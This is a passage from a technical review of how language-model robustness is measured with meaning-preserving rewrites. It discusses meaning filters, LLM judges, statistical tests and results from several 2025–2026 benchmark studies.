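| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
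| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, success on SNLI rose from 7.2% to 69.8%, compared with 31.2% without the sentence threshold and 9.0% without the grammar checker.

TextFooler's high success rate evidently depended on substitutes that only loosely matched the original words. But the strict thresholds must also block some good synonyms, so the low success rates may understate how often true synonyms can fool BERT. People also did not rate the NLI rewrites. Thresholds chosen on reviews may be too loose for NLI, where replacing "kid" with "girl" is enough to change the label.

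### Perplexity and edit distance

LIT uses perplexity to choose among candidate sentences. Perplexity can reveal grammatical errors such as "They does a good job", but it is calculated without the original sentence, so it can't detect when a fluent candidate has changed the meaning.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It is an unreliable check on meaning, because a small edit can change the meaning and a large one can preserve it. The same problem applies to the word counts for StylePTB's transfers and to Wang and colleagues' limit on changed words.

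TextFlint, by Gui and colleagues, can filter rewrites by perplexity, edit distance, the share of words replaced, sentence-vector similarity, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Perplexity helps find broken sentences, and edit distance helps find rewrites that changed nothing or far more than the tester intended. Passing these two filters is not evidence that a rewrite means the same as the original.

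### Entailment in both directions

A better automatic check accepts a rewrite only if an NLI model predicts that it and the original entail each other, as in the filter for model-written synonyms. Unlike a similarity score, this check can in principle detect a one-way loss of information, as when a script deletes a prepositional phrase.

Checking entailment in both directions is only as reliable as the NLI model used. The BERT model tested on HANS almost always accepted inferences that reversed who did what to whom, so it would probably accept a passive rewrite with the same error in both directions. The Dutch models that often missed the entailment between two word orders of a sentence would reject many good rewrites.

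Filtering can also make a test too easy. If the rewrites are for testing NLI models, the filter tends to remove those that preserve meaning but are hard for such models to recognise as equivalent. These are the rewrites most likely to expose a weakness, so people should also check a sample of the rejected items.

### Large models as judges

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers asked a large language model directly whether two texts mean the same thing. The answer depends on the standard set in the prompt. The judge prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) gives "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "A cat is lying on a mat" as an example of fully preserved meaning. The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because a cat can lie on a mat awake. Yet the same prompt treats dropping "red" from "a red car" as a change of meaning.

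Judges can also give different verdicts on the same edit. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a DeepSeek model rejected a rewrite that only changed "often" to "always". When a broader rewrite included the same change, the model identified it but classed it as minor and approved the text. It rejected the broader rewrite when the prompt included a checklist. A review of 24 source–rewrite pairs found that 20 also contained an unplanned change, which is a good reason to apply one small transformation at a time.

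The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low consistency when the prompt is paraphrased. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question by asking which operations turned one sentence into the other, and where. When a test uses a fixed transformation, the tester already knows which operation to expect, so any other operation in the answer is a warning sign.

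The *perturber* service, which IBM Research presented in October 2026, comes with ratings of its 68 operations by a model judge, Llama-3.3-70B. A different model wrote the rewrites. The judge compared 313 pairs of texts, and the evaluation also recorded edit distance to show that the judge was not just accepting texts that had hardly changed.

The judge accepted every rewrite that changed only formatting, surface conventions such as quotation marks, or padding around the text. It accepted 74% in the word-level group, which mixes synonyms with typing errors and dropped words. The average acceptance rate was 67% for operations meant to preserve meaning and 15% for those meant to change the content, so the judge could distinguish large changes from harmless ones.

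These rates are weak evidence about any one operation, because all the pairs come from only six input texts. *perturber* presents them as a demonstration rather than a validated ranking. In one of its examples, an operation turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as the same, even though a question that begins that way asks for a reason rather than the name of a city.

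*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) provides a better test by comparing two judges with human labels. In the 529 pairs, reviews had been edited to change what they said about food or service, and 89 of the edits had failed. Together, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, up from 83% before screening. They also rejected half of the correct edits, though some of those had faults that the human labels didn't cover. When the judges saw accepted edits again in a new order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them.

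### Shared blind spots

A judge model is least useful when it makes the same mistakes about meaning as the model that wrote the rewrites. Llama-3.3-70B is the judge in *perturber*, and Kostić and colleagues also used it to write their rewrites. If it replaced "Hierarchy of needs" with "Ladder of necessities" because it treated the two phrases as equivalent, it would probably accept the replacement when judging it.

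Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty, and a judge accepts every good rewrite and catches 84% of the faulty ones. It accepts 916 rewrites, 16 of them faulty. A second judge also accepts every good rewrite, but it has the same misunderstanding that caused 60 of the faults. It misses all 60 and catches 84% of the other 40, so it accepts about 966 rewrites, about 66 of them faulty. The second judge is much worse, but its higher acceptance rate makes the rewrites look better.

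Agreement between related models doesn't show that their judgments are correct, because they may have learned the same mistakes. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) chose a small Qwen3 model as its judge after finding an average difference of 1.4% in judgment accuracy from a much larger Qwen3 model. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies may still learn from much of the same text.

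*Decodability Is Not Validity* plants known errors among the rewrites, which sets a useful minimum standard for a judge. But planted errors are limited to those somebody thought of, so a judge could catch them all and still miss the errors that the rewriting model makes unintentionally.

If the model under test also misses the change in meaning, faulty items can raise its score, because it repeats its old answer and the uncorrected answer key counts that as correct. Only a check by people, or by another source that doesn't depend on these models, can reveal this.

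### A worked check for passive conversion

Suppose a tester has converted the premises of 1,000 NLI items from active to passive and wants to keep the old labels. A check could go as follows:

1. Before sampling, remove conversions that lost the agent, and sentences with two quantifiers or with a quantifier and a negation.
2. Draw 200 of the remaining items at random, with no more than one rewrite per original item.
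3. Mix in 20 passives with deliberately reversed roles. Morris and colleagues recommend adding easy items with known answers and rejecting the work of people who do badly on them.
4. Have three people label each rewritten pair without seeing the original premise or the old label. Tell them to assume that both sentences describe the same event, if the original test did. Have three others label the original pairs.
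5. Count the items for which the majority rejects the old label, or for which there is no majority, after the rewrite but not before it. Leave the planted items out of the count.

Suppose the count is 10 of 200, an error rate of 5%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, gives the range of plausible rates. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

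[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, the interval is 2.7% to 9.0%. Each wrong label can remove at most one correct answer from a model's score, so wrong labels could plausibly explain up to 9 points of an accuracy drop. Faulty passives might account for all of a 4-point drop, but at least 6 points of a 15-point drop probably have another cause.

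A narrower interval requires many more items. The approximate sample size for a margin of ±*d* is

*n* ≈ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

If the error rate is 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points requires labeling about 460 items. Estimating it to within 1 point requires about 1,800, which is more than this 1,000-item test contains, so having people label every item may be simpler.

The tester should also read the ten faulty items. If six of them contain "deliberately" or a similar adverb, the tester can add a rule that excludes such sentences. The tester then has to measure the error rate on a fresh sample, because the rule was chosen to fit the faults in the first one.

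## What the transformations show about current models

In February 2026, Kostić and colleagues compared synonym replacement with grammatical rewrites on 23 language models. They found that synonym replacement hurt performance far more on one benchmark and somewhat more on the other two, and concluded that models rely more on surface wording than on grammatical structure. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 did not find the same ranking of the two transformations, and faulty rewrites may explain part of the disagreement.

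### Scores on three benchmarks

The models range from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered three sets of questions without seeing worked examples. The first two sets are 15,858 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions about passages from SQuAD. The third set, AMEGA, has 135 open-ended questions about 20 medical cases. A language model grades the answers against 1,337 criteria drawn from clinical guidelines and awards up to 50 points per case.

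| Benchmark and score | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in percent | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, F1 in percent | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

To check whether a model's drop could be due to chance, Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test. It ignores the items whose result stays the same. Let *B* be the number of items that go from right to wrong and *H* the number that go from wrong to right. If the rewriting makes no difference on average, *B* and *H* should be about equal, and the statistic

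χ² = (*B* − *H*)² / (*B* + *H*)

will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

A drop of 2 percentage points on 1,000 questions means *B* − *H* = 20. If *B* is 30 and *H* is 10, the statistic is 10 and the drop is significant. If *B* is 110 and *H* is 90, the statistic is 2 and the drop is not significant, although five times as many results have changed.

The significance levels therefore give some information about consistency. On SQuAD, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-Small-3.2 each lost 1.9 points of exact-match accuracy after the grammatical rewrites, a net loss of 19 correct answers. Only Mistral-Small's drop was significant. Since 19²/3.84 is about 94, about 94 or more of GPT-OSS-20B's results must have changed, and fewer of Mistral-Small's.

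MMLU, like the NLI tests of Salvatore and colleagues, has so many items that even very small drops are statistically significant. Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model, scored 25.7%, barely better than guessing, and its drop of 0.9 points was significant at the 0.1% level.

### Changes in ranking

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of models, it asks whether the same one is ahead in both rankings. If *C* pairs keep their order and *D* pairs reverse it, then

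τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so the approximate number of reversed pairs can be calculated from τ.

| Benchmark | τ, synonyms | Pairs reversed | τ, grammar | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 3 | 0.99 | 1 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 9 | 0.87 | 16 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 14 | 0.87 | 16 |

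The ranking hardly changed on MMLU, where synonyms lowered the scores most. It changed more on the other two benchmarks. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD after synonym replacement. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle.

This fall in rank matters less than it might seem, because the models' scores were very close. One of the SQuAD scores is semantic answer similarity, which gives partial credit to an answer that means roughly the same as the one in the key. By this score, three of the four models that overtook GPT-4.1-Nano finished within 0.2 points of it. The rewrites mostly changed the order of models that had scored nearly the same on the original test.

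### Spoiled questions or reliance on wording?

The larger effect of synonyms on MMLU is weak evidence that models are more sensitive to changes in words than in grammar generally, because the synonym test also changes more of the text. In the question about Maslow, the synonym version rewords the question and all four options, whereas the grammatical version leaves the options unchanged. A fairer comparison would change the same amount of text in both tests, or at least report separate results for questions whose options stayed the same.

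Kostić and colleagues report no human check that would show how many rewrites are faulty, but it is easy to estimate roughly how many it would take to produce the drop. Suppose that a share *q* of the rewritten questions is spoiled, so that models can only guess among the four options and get 25% of them right. Suppose also that the model answers the other questions as well as before. If its original accuracy is *a* percent, its new accuracy is (1 − *q*)*a* + 25*q*, so

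drop = *q*(*a* − 25).

Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, scored 80.4% and lost 9.3 points, which gives *q* = 9.3/55.4, or about 17%. The table applies the same share to other models. The last column divides each model's observed drop by the number of points by which its original accuracy exceeded 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Observed drop | Predicted drop | Share of accuracy above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
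| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 85.5% | 9.4 | 10.2 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 84.9% | 8.8 | 10.1 | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 80.4% | 9.3 | 9.3 (used to set *q*) | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 66.0% | 9.7 | 6.9 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 62.8% | 8.1 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 57.2% | 5.7 | 5.4 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 25.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |

The prediction is close for Gemma-3-4B, too low for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and slightly too high for the strongest models. A single share of spoiled questions therefore can't explain every result, but it does explain the main pattern, which is that models with higher original accuracy lost more. Across all 23 models, the correlation between original accuracy and the drop is 0.94.

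A 17% share would not be unusual. About one in six of the WordNet rewrites that Salvatore checked was faulty, and annotators rejected a quarter of the word replacements that GPT-4o wrote for FLUKE. But a model doesn't always have to guess when a question is spoiled. Many models could still pick "Ladder of necessities" by elimination. If Llama-3.3-70B got half of the spoiled questions right, *q* would have to be 31% to explain its whole drop, which seems high. Spoiled questions probably account for part of the drop, perhaps a large part, but not all of it.

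Reliance on wording can produce exactly the same pattern. Suppose every rewrite is sound, but a model can answer some questions only in the wording it was trained on. If the rewrites leave it guessing on a share *q* of the questions it could originally answer without guessing, its accuracy again drops by *q*(*a* − 25), so the accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations.

Results for individual questions could help show whether accuracy fell because the synonyms spoiled some questions or because the models relied on the original wording. If a question is spoiled, nearly all models should do badly on it, so their new errors should fall on the same questions. Reliance on wording depends on what each model saw in training, so those errors should vary more from model to model. Asking people who know the subject to answer both versions would be a more direct test. A tester could also restore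 the technical terms but keep the other synonyms, to see how much of the lost accuracy returns.

The effect of model size varies by benchmark. On MMLU, larger models lost more points after synonym replacement, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. For grammatical rewrites, the correlation was 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. Kostić and colleagues conclude that greater size can reduce robustness.

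But larger models are usually more accurate, so their scores on a multiple-choice test can drop further before reaching the level of guessing. Either explanation of the drop would therefore produce a positive correlation on MMLU. A fairer comparison uses the share of above-chance accuracy (accuracy above 25%) that each model lost. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21% and Llama-3.3-70B 17%, while Qwen3-4B lost 24% and Qwen3-235B 16%. The three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) all lost 18% or 19%. Larger models were at least as robust as smaller ones in these three families, which fits the results on SQuAD and AMEGA.

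### Lexical and syntactic paraphrases in *Brittlebench*

*Brittlebench* also separates word changes from grammar changes. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Three annotators rated a sample of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. The table shows average accuracy over the six benchmarks when prompts include no worked examples, and a negative drop means that accuracy rose.

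| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, lexical | Drop, syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 4.83 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 66.41% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 64.67% | −1.92 | −2.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 43.48% | −2.73 | −1.78 |

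Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.83 points on the lexical paraphrases, compared with 9.3 when Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms. The benchmarks and the rewriting models differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the model relied heavily on familiar words in general, its score should have fallen by more than a point on the paraphrases. Seven of the eight models scored lower on the syntactic paraphrases than on the lexical ones, though usually by less than one point, so the greater sensitivity to words doesn't appear here either.

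These small drops may overstate how robust the models are. As *Brittlebench* points out, a language model tends to standardise the text it paraphrases, which could make some questions easier. High ratings for paraphrase quality don't rule this out.

GPT-5 is the exception, but its drop may have little to do with synonyms or grammar. It lost 3.68 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation marks. Its drop also varies greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for its largest paraphrase drop.

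The largest drops in *Brittlebench* come from changes to formatting. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 21.6 points. This matters for how to read its finding that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' results. If a model solves a share *p*ᵢ of the versions of question *i*, the part of the variance due to the prompt is the average of

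*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

This is zero for a question the model always or never gets right, and highest for one it gets right half the time. The calculation combines quotation marks, typing errors and added instructions with paraphrases, so the figure of one half doesn't measure sensitivity to synonyms or sentence structure.

### Free paraphrases

Two studies from 2025 let a language model paraphrase each question freely but kept the answer options unchanged. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, models changed their answer between wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about as well and one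 did better. The models' rankings stayed nearly the same, with τ above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the task. GPT-4o mini had instructions to avoid negations, which is risky for a question about which option is *not* true. It also had instructions to complete sentence fragments. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, the model must choose the best continuation of a passage. If the passage breaks off mid-sentence and the paraphraser completes it, the new ending may conflict with the correct option.

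Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases keep the meaning because the number of different answers rises steadily as they add more paraphrases. But adding versions of a question can never lower that number, whatever the versions mean. The researchers leave manual checks to future work.

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used only items that end in a question mark, to avoid unfinished sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question once. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight orders.

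| Questions | Original wording | Gemini's paraphrase | Claude's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Mathematics | 59.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |

Results on individual questions changed, although average accuracy on general knowledge barely did. For the final benchmark, Choi kept the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was right in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. These made up 24% of the 13,068 general-knowledge questions and 39% of the 18,542 mathematics questions. The criterion is strict, because one wrong answer in any order makes a wording fail.

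Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. The score, XParaCon, is

−log₂(average standard deviation),

so higher is better, and each additional point halves the average deviation. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, which corresponds to a deviation of 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, or about 9 points. The comparison is unfair to Llama-3.1-8B, because the benchmark consists of questions on which that model was inconsistent.

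Additional training on paraphrased questions cut Llama-3.1-8B's deviation on general knowledge from 22 to 16 points. Some of this improvement may come from the prompt, because only the retrained model's prompt included instructions to restate the question and check the answer against the new wording. The retrained model also became more consistent on mathematics, but its accuracy there fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

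### How the answers are scored

A model can also appear sensitive to wording because the scoring method rejects some of its correct answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They traced much of the measured sensitivity to two common scoring methods: comparing the probabilities of possible answers and requiring a strict match with the answer key. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores and model rankings varied less between prompts.

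The objection applies to the SQuAD results of Kostić and colleagues, who scored the same answers in three ways. Exact match requires the wording in the answer key, F1 gives credit for shared words, and the third score is semantic answer similarity. The table shows the average drops in percentage points over the 23 models.

| SQuAD score | Synonyms | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4.2 | 2.7 |
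| F1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Semantic answer similarity | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered exact-match scores clearly more than changing the grammar did, but it lowered semantic-similarity scores hardly any more. Semantic similarity gives partial credit, which makes both drops smaller but doesn't explain why the gap between them nearly disappears. On this benchmark, models' greater sensitivity to word changes depends largely on the scoring method.

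The objection also applies to Lunardi and colleagues, who took the most probable next token as the model's answer. Their six weakest models have almost identical accuracies, for example 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag and 23% on MMLU. This would happen if all six answered every question with the same option number, which would also make them perfectly consistent. This may be why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (0.79).

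Scoring probably explains less of the drop on MMLU, where a capable model only has to name one of four options. The weakest model in the study by Kostić and colleagues scored 13.3% there, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies probably didn't name a valid option. But the strongest models also lost 8 to 10 points. A more lenient judge would not help if the transformation spoiled the question, because the model's choice may not match the answer key.

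### FLUKE across six tasks

Of these studies, FLUKE has the most thorough human checks. Annotators relabelled the rewritten items for the four classification tasks without seeing the old labels, and Otmakhova and colleagues checked the labels for instructions and mathematics themselves. The scores below, like those for passives, count results that change in either direction.

The table adds two tests to the results for passives. The first replaces words with synonyms, more general or more specific words, idioms or invented words. The second adds negation by inserting "not" or "seldom", using a double negative, or replacing a word with an opposite, such as "afraid" with "fearless". The averages cover the same models as before.

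| Task | Words replaced, average | Words replaced, GPT-5 | Negation, average | Negation, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 9.2% | 10.0% | 24.4% | 22.4% |
| Following instructions | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| Recognition of names | 6.5% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Sentiment | 4.1% | 1.0% | 19.1% | 16.7% |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 6.1% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| School mathematics | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12.8% | 7.0% |

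On all six tasks, replacing words changed fewer results on average than converting sentences to the passive. For GPT-5, replacing words changed more results on five of the six tasks, but only by about one item per task. These results don't support a general rule that models are more sensitive to words than to grammar.

Negation had a much larger effect on every task except name recognition, where it seldom matters to the answer. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the answer key when negation changed the correct answer, so a model that answered the altered question correctly would not lose points. In mathematics, they found that models often failed to account for the altered premise, and they suspect the models had memorised the original problems.

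Otmakhova and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are sometimes less robust than other language models. In name recognition, an average of 13.0% of DeepSeek-R1's results changed, compared with 6.4% to 7.5% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. But the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes a model's output vary from run to run, and the other three at 0. At least 8% of DeepSeek-R1's results changed on every one of the 17 tests, even those with a single misspelling. Random variation could explain much of this instability, but it can't explain why the two reasoning models were the most stable of the five on mathematics.

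Prompting a model to reason step by step helped only slightly in *Brittlebench*, reducing the average drop for Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.79 to 2.38 points. That test used typing errors, deleted stopwords and extra spaces, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps with synonyms or passives.

Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 family, on school mathematics:

| Test | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
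|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Active to passive | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |

The 70-billion-parameter model was far more stable than the smallest one when the rewrite kept the meaning, but only slightly more stable under negation. The two larger models differ by at most four questions out of 100, too few to show that the largest model is less robust.

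### The newest models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are the most advanced models in these studies, and stronger models have since replaced them. For 2026 models, there is more direct evidence about edits that change the answer. For example, when Yoon and colleagues negated questions, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the answers they had given to the original questions.

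*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, covers newer models but does not test a fixed transformation. A model passes a family of four easy questions only if all 16 of its answers are right.

The best five models got about 97% of answers right and passed about 86% of the families, where passing a family requires getting all 16 answers right. If their errors were independent, they would have passed only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, so the errors must be concentrated in particular families. But if the models had gotten every answer wrong in the families they failed, they would have passed about 97%. The newest models therefore still get some versions or repeats of an easy question right and others wrong.
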